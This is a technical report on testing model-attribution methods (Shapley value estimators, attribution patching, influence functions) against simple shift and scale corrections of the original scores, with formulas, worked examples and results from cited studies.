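# Testing attribution methods against simple baselines: shifting or scaling the original scores

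## Attribution scores and why a new method needs a simple comparison

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by dividing credit for it among the items that produced it. An attribution is a list of scores showing how much each item contributed. The items may be features of the input (words in a prompt, columns in a table), internal components of the model, or examples in its training data. Separate research communities developed the methods for each kind of item. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that the methods still share most of their techniques, such as perturbing an item and recording the change in output, taking gradients, or fitting a linear approximation.

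Attribution methods usually estimate the quantity people want, because calculating it directly takes too much computation. Much of the research proposes better estimates, and the usual evidence for a proposal is that its scores are closer to the directly calculated quantity than the older scores were. But if the older scores were all too high by roughly the same amount, subtracting one number from every score would also have brought them closer, without a new method.

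### One prediction and its scores

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses the predicted price of an apartment as an example. The model predicts €300,000, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000, so four facts about this apartment have to account for the −€10,000 difference. The table gives Molnar's scores in thousands of euros, alongside three invented estimates that are each wrong in a different way.

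| Feature value | Exact score | Estimate, all too high | Estimate, half size | Estimate, mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park nearby | 30 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Area of 50 m² | 10 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Second floor | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Cats banned | −50 | −45 | −25 | −50 |
| Sum | −10 | 10 | −5 | −10 |

An item's residual is its exact score minus its estimated score. In the "all too high" column, every residual is −5, so subtracting 5 from each estimate (a shift) makes the whole column exact. Doubling each estimate (a scale) does the same for the half-size column, even though that column has the largest average error of the three, 11.25.

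The mixed column is harder to fix. Its residuals are 10, −15, 5 and 0. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, cannot lower the average error of 7.5. Fixing the column requires information about individual features. For example, the estimate ranks the floor area above the park, while the exact scores rank the park higher. The estimated scores still have the correct sum, so checking only the sum would not reveal these errors.

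### Features: Shapley values and their estimates

The exact scores in the table are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players; here the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. Features outside $S$ take stand-in values, from a fixed input or from randomly drawn data. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

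$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, which is the change in output when $i$ is added to the features already in $S$. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the weight in front of the brackets as a probability. If the features are added in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ are added before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when $i$ is added.

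In the apartment example, the cat ban can be added to eight subsets of the other three features. One of them contains the park and the floor area, and its weight is 2!·1!/4!, or one twelfth. Molnar computes a single draw for this subset, taking the missing values from another apartment. The model predicts €310,000 with the ban and €320,000 without it, so the ban's marginal contribution is −€10,000. Averaging over more draws, then taking the weighted average over all eight subsets, gives the ban's score of −€50,000.

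Shapley values always add up to the output minus the output at the starting point:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x'),$$

where $x$ is the input and $x'$ the reference input, the point from which the attribution measures change. With an average over data as the starting point, the average prediction replaces $f(x')$. This property is efficiency. Other writers call it completeness, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the widely used SHAP method, call a version of it local accuracy. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies efficiency together with three further conditions: interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and scores combine linearly when games do.

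Computing these unique scores exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, where $d$ is the number of features. Twenty features require more than a million evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Sampling random orderings gives an estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. If a program samples separately for each feature, chance pushes some scores up and others down, much as in the mixed column.

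Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, instead fits all the scores at once by weighted regression on sampled subsets, with efficiency as a constraint. Its residuals therefore sum to zero, as they do in the mixed column, so there is no average error for a shift to remove.

A network trained to produce scores has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues describe masking networks that, after one round of training, score the features of any new input in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). A network trained to predict Shapley values works the same way. Such a network can score every feature of an input too high unless its designers build in efficiency.

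### Components: activation patching and attribution patching

Researchers use component attribution to find which parts of a network drive a particular behaviour. These parts can be attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, or single neurons. Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives the example of a prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and John hands over a bag, so the model should name Mary as the recipient. In a corrupted prompt, Mary hands over the bag, so the right answer is John. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation (its internal output) with its value from the original, clean prompt. The component's effect is the resulting change in the model's preference between the two names.

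In symbols, let $M(a)$ be the preference as a function of the component's activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes to $a$. Activation patching measures $\Delta$, and attribution patching replaces it with a straight-line estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta .$$

A single backward pass, which runs through the network in reverse, computes the gradient $\nabla M$ for every component. Attribution patching can therefore score all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1,200 attention heads, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching needs about 1/30,000 as much computation in this case. He recommends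 using it to generate hypotheses that slower methods then check, and warns that it works poorly on large activations, such as the whole stream of information passing between layers.

The straight line misses curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the residual as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, records how the gradient changes as the activation moves, and $\Phi$ is a smaller remainder. The curvature comes from everything downstream of the component, including later layers, and a correction that looks only at the component itself misses most of it. Each component has its own $\delta$ and its own $H$. Nothing in the formula, then, makes the errors equal across components.

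*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that many components' residuals share one sign on a single prompt, in which case a shift helps. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two failure modes in which attribution patching gives low scores to components that matter. A shift can't move these components up the ranking, because it adds the same number to every score.

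### Training examples: influence functions and retraining

For training data the exact quantity is the effect of leaving an example out. Someone removes the example, retrains the model and records how its loss (its error measure) on a test input changes. Repeating this for each of $n$ examples takes $n$ retrainings. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took from robust statistics and applied to modern machine learning, avoid the retraining. The calculation lowers the weight of one example by a tiny amount, finds how fast the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ move in response, and extends that rate in a straight line to full removal. For a training example $z$ and a test input $z_{\text{test}}$ it gives

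$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after retraining without $z$, and $H$ now the Hessian of the average training loss. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Deep networks do not meet that condition, though Koh and Liang found the estimates still informative there.

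The typical error here looks like the one in the half-size column. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed whole groups of examples in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. The predicted effects ranked the groups much as retraining did but were usually too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) likewise write in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that influence functions capture the qualitative behaviour but often miss the scale.

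It would be natural to conclude that one multiplier fixes the problem. Whether it does depends on a detail of the mathematics, which Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, make explicit. Influence functions keep $H$ as it was with all the examples in place, but removing an example changes $H$. For logistic regression and its relatives, allowing for that change multiplies the estimated parameter change for example $i$ by

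$$\frac{1}{1-h_i},$$

where $h_i$, the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature the example supplies by itself. If every example has a leverage near 0.1, every factor is about 1.11 and a common scale does the job. If leverages run from 0.1 to 0.5, the factors run from 1.11 to 2, and any common scale leaves some examples too low and others too high. Error measured against plain influence functions does not separate these cases. A method with one factor per example would beat them in both, and only in the case of unequal leverages would it need its extra detail.

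### Two meanings of "baseline"

In much of the feature-attribution literature, a baseline is the reference input. Sarpong and Commey use the word this way, and they use the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1) to show how much the choice of baseline matters. Each feature gets half the credit when the reference input is (0, 0), because neither has any effect without the other. The second feature gets all the credit when the reference input is (1, 0), because only that feature changed. Both attributions are correct for their reference inputs, so a difference between attributions with different reference inputs is not evidence that either is wrong.

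Elsewhere in machine learning, a baseline is a method that a new one should outperform. In their paper on exact measurements, Zhang and colleagues compare their method with a "main baseline" that uses the same amount of computation to check the largest scores, but in an appendix they also use "baseline" for the unpatched run of the model. From here on, this report uses "baseline" only for a simple comparison method and calls the starting point of an attribution the reference input.

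### What the comparison isolates

Suppose a new method reduces the average error of the original attribution scores by 20%. Part of the original error may have been common to all the items, and the rest particular to each. Removing either part lowers the average, so the 20% reduction does not establish that the new method learned anything about individual items. To find out, an experimenter can first apply the best available shift or scale to the original scores and use the corrected scores as the baseline. The comparison then shows whether the new method improves on the original scores by more than one or two fitted numbers would.

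Comparison with a simple baseline can be a demanding test. In the single-prompt version of their method, Zhang and colleagues measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median residual, and add it to the score of every unmeasured component. They offer this single-number correction as a serious way to reduce error. A more elaborate method that adjusts each component separately should outperform it if the separate adjustments carry real information.

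How much the distinction matters depends on what the scores are for. A researcher choosing which attention heads to study mainly needs their order, which a shift cannot improve. Someone pricing a supplier's training data also needs the sizes, and may be content with applying the same correction to every score. There appears to be no standard benchmark for this comparison. The evidence is scattered across studies of Shapley estimates, attribution patching, influence functions and saliency maps (images that mark the pixels a model relied on), most of which were designed to test something else.

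## How a shift or a scale is computed

A shift or a scale corrects a whole attribution with one number. A label-free correction computes that number without any exact scores, usually from the model's outputs. A fitted correction estimates it from a few exact scores and applies it to other items, whose exact scores are held back for the test. An oracle correction uses the test's own exact scores to pick the best possible number. Oracle corrections are no use for explaining a model, since anyone with all the exact scores can report those instead, but they show the most that a shift or scale could achieve.

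A small example can illustrate every formula. A model has four features with exact Shapley values (4, 2, 1, −1), so its output is 6 above the output at the reference input. The example uses two original attributions: a "too-low" one, (3, 1, 0, −2), where every score is 1 below the exact one, and a "half-size" one, (2, 1, 0.5, −0.5), where every score is half the exact one. Here $a_i$ is the original score of item $i$, $\phi_i$ is its exact score, $r_i=\phi_i-a_i$ is its residual, $d$ is the number of items, and $T$ is the sum of the exact scores, which is 6 in this example. The squared error, $\sum_i r_i^2$, is 4 for the too-low attribution and 5.5 for the half-size one.

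### Splitting the efficiency gap equally

The efficiency gap is the amount by which the original scores miss the required sum:

$$G=T-\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i .$$

The simplest label-free shift divides the gap $G$ equally among the $d$ features, so each corrected score is $a_i+G/d$. Computing the shift requires only the original scores and the model's outputs at the input and the reference input. The too-low scores sum to 2, so the gap is 4, and adding 1 to each score makes all four exact. The half-size scores sum to 3, so the gap is 3. Splitting it equally gives (2.75, 1.75, 1.25, 0.25) and lowers the squared error from 5.5 to 3.25, but the last feature now has a positive score even though it lowers the output.

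Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, brought this formula into a widely cited Shapley estimator. They took it from a 1998 paper on cooperative games by Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, and call it additive efficient normalization. It comes with a guarantee, which takes two lines to prove. Adding any number $c$ to every score changes the squared error to

$$\sum_i (r_i-c)^2=\sum_i r_i^2-2c\sum_i r_i+dc^2 .$$

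Exact Shapley values sum to $T$, so the residuals sum to $G$. Putting $c=G/d$ into the formula leaves

$$\sum_i r_i^2-\frac{G^2}{d}.$$

The squared error therefore falls by exactly $G^2/d$, however the errors are spread over the features. For the half-size attribution, it falls by 9/4, or 2.25, from 5.5 to 3.25.

Jethani and colleagues prove the improvement geometrically. All the lists of $d$ scores that sum to $T$ form a flat surface in $d$-dimensional space, and the exact scores are one point on it. Adding the same number to every score moves an attribution at right angles to this surface, because the differences between any two points on the surface sum to zero. The equal split is thus a projection: it moves the original attribution to the nearest point on the surface. The original, corrected and exact scores form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras' theorem the corrected scores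 are closer to the exact ones than the original scores were. (The appendix with this proof prints the correction with a minus sign. The plus sign in the main text is the right one.)

The first formula also shows that the shift $c=G/d$ minimizes squared error. For estimates of Shapley values, the label-free shift is therefore the same as the oracle shift, so anyone proposing a new estimator can compute the best possible shift of the old one from two model outputs.

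The guarantee does not cover absolute error. Suppose three of four scores are exact and the fourth is 4 too low. The equal split adds 1 to each, which lowers the squared error from 16 to 12 but raises the sum of the absolute errors from 4 to 6. The formula also requires knowing the sum of the exact scores. In activation patching, for example, components interact, so their measured effects need not add up to a known total, and without one there is no gap to split.

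Another problem is that even features that never affect the output get a share of the gap. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, leave some features out of the split. They first score each feature by averaging its effect when it is the only feature present and its effect when it joins all the others. They then divide the remaining gap equally among the features for which at least one of these effects is nonzero, leaving the others at zero. They prove that this is the smallest change, in squared distance, that restores efficiency while keeping those zeros.

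If the excluded features have exact scores of zero, the proof above applies to the $m$ features that remain, and the squared error falls by $G^2/m$, which is more than $G^2/d$. But a feature that has no effect alone or alongside all the others can still matter alongside some of them, and Hiraki and colleagues accept that their rule may give such a feature a score of zero. The rule also goes slightly beyond a shift, because it adds a number to some scores and nothing to others.

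### How much the equal split contributed to FastSHAP

FastSHAP trains a neural network to produce all the Shapley values for an input in one forward pass, and the training needs no exact Shapley values. The program draws a random subset of features, adds up the network's scores for that subset, and compares the sum with the change in the model's output when only those features are present. Among scores that satisfy efficiency, the Shapley values minimise the squared difference, provided the subsets are drawn in the right proportions. Jethani and colleagues therefore needed a way to enforce efficiency, and they tested the equal split both as part of the network during training and as a step applied afterwards. The distances below are average distances from the values Kernel SHAP reaches at convergence.

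| Use of the equal split | Distance, census data (12 features) | Distance, bankruptcy data (96 features) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |
| After training only | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| During and after training | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |

Applying the shift after training shortened the distance by 19% on the census data and by almost nothing on the bankruptcy data. The number of features should account for some of this difference. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, $G^2$ would on average equal the squared error, and the equal split would remove $1/d$ of it, which is about 8% for the 12 census features and 1% for the 96 bankruptcy features. The 19% reduction in distance on the census data is a reduction of roughly a third in squared error, well above 8%, which suggests that the census errors had a common part.

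Training with the equal split in place did much more. Compared with no normalization, it shortened the distance by 54% on the census data and 28% on the bankruptcy data. Part of the census improvement comes from the shift alone. Compared with applying the shift after training, the improvement on the census data is 44%. This is the better estimate of the effect of changing the training, because finished scores can be shifted without retraining. On the bankruptcy data, the two comparisons give nearly the same result.

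The researchers also added a penalty for the efficiency gap to the training objective, which increased these distances in every setting. For images, they used neither the penalty nor the equal split and reported that the explanations were still high-quality.

### Splitting the gap by estimation variance

Random sampling estimates some features' scores more precisely than others, and it seems wasteful to correct them all by the same amount. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, give larger corrections to features with noisier estimates. They follow a similar step in the sampling explainer of the SHAP software. Their own scores describe how a feature moves a whole probability distribution over several classes, but for ordinary scores the correction amounts to

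$$a_i+G\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the estimate for feature $i$. A sampling program can compute the variances from the draws it has already made, so this correction is label-free too. (The published formula includes a small constant, which leaves less than a millionth of the gap uncorrected.)

If the estimates have independent errors and only the sum of those errors is known, the best linear guess at each error is a share of the sum proportional to that error's variance. The weighted split should therefore be more accurate on average than the equal split, provided the variances are right and sampling noise caused the gap.

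The weighted split can still increase the error for a single prediction. Suppose the sampling variances for the too-low attribution are in the ratio 7:1:1:1. The weighted split divides the gap of 4 into 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, giving (5.8, 1.4, 0.4, −1.6). The sum is right, but the squared error rises from 4 to 4.32. The equal split would have removed the error entirely, because every score was too low by the same amount, regardless of its variance.

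The weighted split adds different amounts to different features, so it is not a shift and can change the features' order. It is a harder baseline for sampling methods to beat than the equal split. If a new estimator beats the equal split but loses to the weighted one, it probably provides no more information about the features than the old estimator's noise levels already did.

### Adding the median or mean residual

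Where the exact scores have no known sum, someone has to measure a few of them. With $S$ as the pilot sample of measured components, the median correction of Zhang and colleagues turns each unmeasured score into

$$a_i+\operatorname{median}_{j\in S} r_j .$$

The correction is fitted to the exact scores of a sample of components and applied to the rest. The measured components keep their exact scores. The size of a residual tends to vary with the size of the score, so a sample of the highest-scoring components would give a residual typical of high scores, while most components have low ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank the components by the size of their scores, divide the ranking into equal groups, and draw the same number at random from each.

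They chose the median because it minimises the sum of absolute errors, which is how they judge the result. The mean minimises the sum of squared errors. With three residuals of 0 and one of 4, the median is 0 and the mean is 1, so using the median leaves the three exact scores unchanged. Zhang and colleagues do use means for a different task, correcting a component's average effect over many prompts. The correction for each component is the mean of its own residuals from earlier prompts, so it differs between components and is no longer a shift.

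An estimated shift can lower the squared error without being very accurate. By the formula in the proof above, adding $c$ lowers the error whenever $c$ has the same sign as the mean residual and is less than twice its size. A shift with the wrong sign raises the error. Zhang and colleagues derive the same condition for the average effect of a single component.

The main drawback is that each exact measurement in the pilot sample could have been used to check one of the largest scores instead. Zhang and colleagues prove that the net gain is the error that the best shift would remove, minus the loss from estimating the median from a sample, minus the error that the forgone checks would have removed. The gain is largest when the residuals share a sign and lie close together. If they are positive and negative in equal numbers, their median is near zero, so the shift removes very little error.

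The bound on the sampling loss depends on the size of the pilot, not on the number of components in the model. With 100 sampled components, the loss has at least a 97% chance of being no greater than it would be if the shift were the 35th or 65th percentile of the residuals instead of the median. The method is therefore well suited to large models, and in the experiments it lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using every measurement for checks.

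### Multiplying until the sum is right

A gap can also be closed by multiplication. The corrected score is

$$k\,a_i,\qquad k=\frac{T}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Scaling uses the same inputs as the equal split and again needs no labels. Zeros stay zero and, as long as the factor is positive, no score changes sign. The half-size attribution sums to 3, so its factor is 2, and scaling makes all its scores exact. But the too-low attribution sums to 2, so its factor is 3 and the result is (9, 3, 0, −6), which raises the squared error from 4 to 52.

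Multiplication moves an attribution along a straight line through zero. That line usually meets the surface of correct sums at a slant, and the attribution may have to travel a long way to get there. The squared error after multiplying by $k$ is

$$\sum_i(\phi_i-ka_i)^2=\sum_i\phi_i^2-2k\sum_i\phi_ia_i+k^2\sum_ia_i^2,$$

which is smallest at $k^*=\sum_i\phi_ia_i/\sum_ia_i^2$. The error falls only if $k$ lies between 1 and $2k^*-1$. For the too-low attribution, $k^*$ is 16/14, so only factors between 1 and about 1.29 help. The factor that corrects the sum depends on the two totals alone, and nothing keeps it inside this range.

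Scaling fails worst when positive and negative scores nearly cancel in the sum. Hiraki and colleagues study a rule called proportional allocation, which multiplies the features' individual effects by a common factor so that they sum to the correct total. In one of their examples, the effects are 10 and −9 and the total should be 15. The effects sum to 1, so the factor is 15 and the scores become 150 and −135. The exact Shapley values are 17 and −2.

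A sum with the wrong sign is worse still, since the factor is then negative and every score changes sign. Another of their examples has separate effects of −3 and 2 and a total of 1. The rule multiplies by −1 and gives 3 and −2, although the exact values are −2 and 3. The first feature lowers the prediction and ends up with the credit for raising it. (The equal split gives the exact values in both examples. It always does when there are two features and the original scores are their separate effects, so these cases flatter it.)

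Hiraki and colleagues designed a version that avoids the reversal, but small sums remained a problem. On California house prices, the proportional rules differed from exact Shapley values by large, erratic amounts, both for a neural network and for a model built from decision trees.

Scaling is much safer when all the original scores are positive. The factor is then an average of the ratios $\phi_i/a_i$, weighted by the original scores, so it cannot exceed the largest of these ratios. This does not guarantee a lower error, but it rules out factors like the 15 above.

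### The rescale rule

There is one situation in which multiplying everything by a common factor follows from how the model works. Suppose a model first combines its features into a single number $h$, and a last stage $g$ turns $h$ into the output. Let $b_i$ be the attribution of feature $i$ for $h$, with the $b_i$ summing to $h-h'$, where $h'$ is the value at the reference input. The rescale rule gives feature $i$ the score

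$$b_i\,\frac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'} .$$

The rule multiplies every feature's earlier score by the same fraction, which is the sum that the new scores should have divided by the sum of the earlier scores. This is equivalent to proportional scaling. The rule uses only the values of $h$ and of the output, not labels.

Suppose the exact scores for $h$ are (3, 1, 0, −2), so $h$ rises by 2. If the last stage triples $h$, the output rises by 6, the factor is 3, and the final scores are (9, 3, 0, −6). The same multiplication ruined the too-low attribution, but it is exactly right here because the last stage triples every feature's contribution.

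The rule comes from DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explained how it relates to Shapley values in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. The rule computes the exact score of $h$ for the last stage, then passes this score back to the features as if the last stage were linear. They describe the result as an approximation that takes about as long as one backward pass and always gives scores with the right sum.

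The approximation can differ from the exact Shapley values when the last stage is nonlinear. For example, let $h=x_1+x_2$, with both features 0 at the reference input, and let the last stage replace negative numbers with zero, as many neural networks do. If $x_1=3$ and $x_2=-2$, then $h$ and the output are both 1, so the factor is 1 and the rule gives (3, −2). The exact Shapley values are (2, −1), because $x_2$ has no effect on the output when it is the only feature present. Both sets of scores correctly sum to 1.

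Chen, Lundberg and Lee later extended the rule to chains of models of different types, such as a neural network whose outputs go into a decision tree model, in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021). If an earlier stage produces several numbers, each has its own factor, and a feature's final score is a sum over all the numbers it influences. They prove, working backwards through the chain, that the scores at every stage sum to the change in the final output, as long as the method used at each stage satisfies efficiency.

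When an intermediate number does not change, the denominator is zero, and they set the fraction to zero. This keeps the sum right but can erase real contributions. In the example above, features of 3 and −3 cancel, so both get a score of zero, although their Shapley values are 1.5 and −1.5. Denominators close to zero are less of a problem than in ordinary proportional scaling, at least for smooth stages, because the fraction is the average slope of $g$ between $h'$ and $h$, which stays moderate if $g$ has no steep parts. But a decision tree has jumps, and a tiny change in $h$ across a jump makes the fraction very large.

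The rule's main advantage is that different organizations can own different stages. Chen and colleagues simulate a bank that predicts whether customers will repay a loan, using its own data together with a fraud score and a credit score from outside companies. The bank calculates how much the credit score contributed to its prediction and sends that number to the credit company. The company divides this number by the change in the credit score and multiplies its own feature attributions by the result. Neither has to reveal its model, but they must agree on the reference inputs.

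With a single reference input, the scores of all the credit company's features are multiplied by the same factor, so the bank's model has no influence on their relative sizes. Chen and colleagues average over many reference inputs, each with its own factor, which allows the bank's model some influence. In tests that removed the five most important features, their scores did about as well as the best methods with access to all three models, and took a small fraction of the time to compute.

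The same paper also scores groups of features, such as the genes in a biological pathway. It adds up the scores of each group's members, which counts a gene more than once if it belongs to several pathways. To restore the total, it multiplies every group score by the same factor. This factor has to be the sum of the feature scores divided by the sum of the group scores (the printed formula inverts this ratio). This is proportional scaling again, and it will have the same problem if positive and negative group scores nearly cancel.

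### Fitting the factor, or the factor and the shift

If some exact scores are available, the factor can be computed from them instead of from the sum. The least-squares factor $k^*$ given above minimises squared error. It is a fitted correction if the exact scores in the formula come from items outside the test, and an oracle correction if they come from the test itself. For the too-low attribution, the oracle factor is about 1.14 and lowers the squared error only from 4 to 3.71, because scaling can do little about a constant offset.

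The squares in the formula give large scores most of the influence, so one badly wrong large score can make the factor wrong for all the others. Noise also lowers the factor. If the original scores have little relation to the exact ones, $k^*$ is close to zero, and the correction shrinks every score to almost nothing. This reduces the squared error but leaves the scores useless as an explanation.

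An affine correction, $k\,a_i+c$, combines a scale with a shift. The least-squares values are those of an ordinary regression line,

$$k=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(\phi_i-\bar\phi)}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2},\qquad c=\bar\phi-k\bar a,$$

where the bars denote averages. It repairs both example attributions, finding $k=1$ and $c=1$ for the too-low scores and $k=2$ and $c=0$ for the half-size ones.

| Correction | Class | Squared error, too-low scores | Squared error, half-size scores |
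|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 5.5 |
| Equal split of the gap | label-free | 0 | 3.25 |
| Scale to the right sum | label-free | 52 | 0 |
| Median residual | oracle | 0 | 3.25 |
| Least-squares factor | oracle | 3.71 | 0 |
| Affine fit | oracle | 0 | 0 |

The two label-free corrections in the table use the same information but give very different results. The required sum provides only one equation, which is not enough to determine whether the scores are offset or the wrong size. One exact score would provide a second. Suppose someone measures the first feature's exact score as 4. For the too-low attribution, the two equations are $3k+c=4$ and $2k+4c=6$, which give a scale of $k=1$ and a shift of $c=1$. In practice the errors are never this regular, so a single measurement would be a poor guide.

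In its general form, the method by Zhang and colleagues uses the original score to predict each residual. The predictor can be a constant, a regression line or a neural network. If it is the line $b\,a_i+c$, the corrected score is $(1+b)a_i+c$, which is an affine correction. But they used only constants in their experiments, so we don't know how much adding a scale would have helped.

Fitting two numbers also risks capturing chance patterns. Two numbers can always exactly match an attribution with only two different scores, so an oracle affine fit means little when there are very few items. A comparison should exclude negative values of $k$, which would reverse the ranking.

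For longer attributions, the squared error that remains after the oracle fit measures how much of the original error belongs to individual features. It equals $(1-\rho^2)\sum_i(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$, where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the original and exact scores. In the apartment example, the estimate with mixed errors has a correlation of about 0.95 with the exact scores. The best affine correction lowers its squared error only from 350 to about 339 (in squared thousands of euros), so almost all of the error belongs to individual features.

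## Reference explanations and what agreement with them shows

A reference explanation is the list of scores that an evaluation treats as correct. Researchers get these scores by computing them on the model they want to explain, by building a model so simple that the scores follow from its formula, or by asking people which parts of the input matter. The result of testing any shift or scale depends on which of these sources they use.

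### Exact computation on a real model

Exact Shapley values cannot be computed in practice for models with many features, so the "exact" scores in published comparisons are often estimates from a long run of a sampling method. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) worked with datasets of 6 to 54 features. Fifty-four features have about 18 quadrillion subsets, and each subset can take many runs of the model, because its output must be averaged over stand-in values for the absent features. The study therefore used Kernel SHAP with a large number of samples as its reference, much as the FastSHAP paper did.

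For the internal components of a model, the reference is a measured intervention, such as activation patching. The measurement involves no approximation, but it holds only for the change the experimenter chose. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used two kinds of change: ablation, which sets a component to zero, and steering, which adds a fixed amount to it. Ablating a component that is already at zero has no effect, while steering it might have a large one.

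Agreement also depends on where the change is made. Xie and Al-Moubayed steered components either at every token (a word or part of a word) in a sentence or only at the last. In one of their two set-ups, the correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the measured effects was 0.210 when they steered at every token and 0.279 when they steered only at the last, although the SHAP scores were the same in both cases.

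Retraining takes more compute than any other reference, and its results are noisy for neural networks. Their starting weights and the order of their training examples are usually random, so two trainings on identical data end with slightly different losses. If removing one example changes the loss by less than this difference, a single retraining mostly measures chance. Averaging over several retrainings reduces the noise but multiplies the compute. Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, but it measures the influence of the group rather than of any one example.

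### Models built to have known scores

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid these drawbacks by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand. The simplest network computes a weighted sum. With a reference input of all zeros, each feature's score is its weight times its value. Other networks each isolate one kind of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another. Lee and colleagues ran seven attribution methods on 1,000 inputs per network and repeated the test with five random versions of each network.

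All seven methods had almost no error on weighted sums. When features interact, however, the model's formula no longer determines the scores, because a joint effect can be divided in more than one way. In one type of network, a yes-or-no feature $c$ selects the weight of a numerical feature $x$. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c=0$ and 3 when $c=1$, and the input is $x=2$, $c=1$. The output is 6, compared with 0 at the reference input. Lee and colleagues' reference formula changes $c$ first, which has no effect while $x$ is zero, and then $x$, which adds 6, so the reference scores for $x$ and $c$ are (6, 0). Shapley values average over both orders. If $x$ comes first, it adds 2 and $c$ then adds 4, so the exact Shapley values are (4, 2).

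Exact Shapley values thus have an error on this test, and since both lists sum to 6, no shift can reduce it. Lee and colleagues measured an average squared error of 0.073 for a Shapley sampling method. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference input to the input, had no error. Some of the 0.073 may be sampling noise, but the rest would remain with any number of samples.

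The reference formula uses the opposite order for cancelling features. If $c$ cancels a contribution of 4 from $x$, the reference scores are (4, −4) and the exact Shapley values are (2, −2). Doubling the Shapley values removes the error for this pair. The two methods divide the credit differently, but someone who had not read the formula might conclude that Shapley values are systematically too small.

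Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data and judged their attributions by the same references. On the interaction data, the error of integrated gradients rose from zero to 0.084. But the trained networks did not predict perfectly, so part of this error may come from networks that never learned the formula.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, allow more complicated models. Each model is a sum of terms, each term depends on some of the features, and a term can itself be a neural network. The value of a term is its exact contribution to the output. A term with two features has only one value, though, while an attribution has a score for each feature. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, links every term to the features in it, puts everything connected by links into one group, and compares the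 sums for each group. Take the model

$$F(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_3^2 .$$

The first two terms share $x_1$, so features 1 and 2 form a group and feature 3 is in a group by itself. The algorithm compares the sum of the first two scores with $x_1+x_1x_2$, and the third score with $x_3^2$.

SHAP scores need one more step, because they measure change from the average prediction. For a term $wx$, the SHAP score is $w(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the feature's average, so a correct score differs from the term by $w\mu$. Carmichael and Scheirer add each group's average contribution back before they compare. They note that earlier evaluations compared SHAP scores directly with a linear model's coefficients, which are a different quantity. With the adjustment, SHAP did far better than the other methods. On an additive model of Boston house prices, its cosine distance from the reference (zero when two lists are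 proportional) was 0.001, compared with 0.709 for LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input. On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, every method's error grew as the formulas gained features and interactions.

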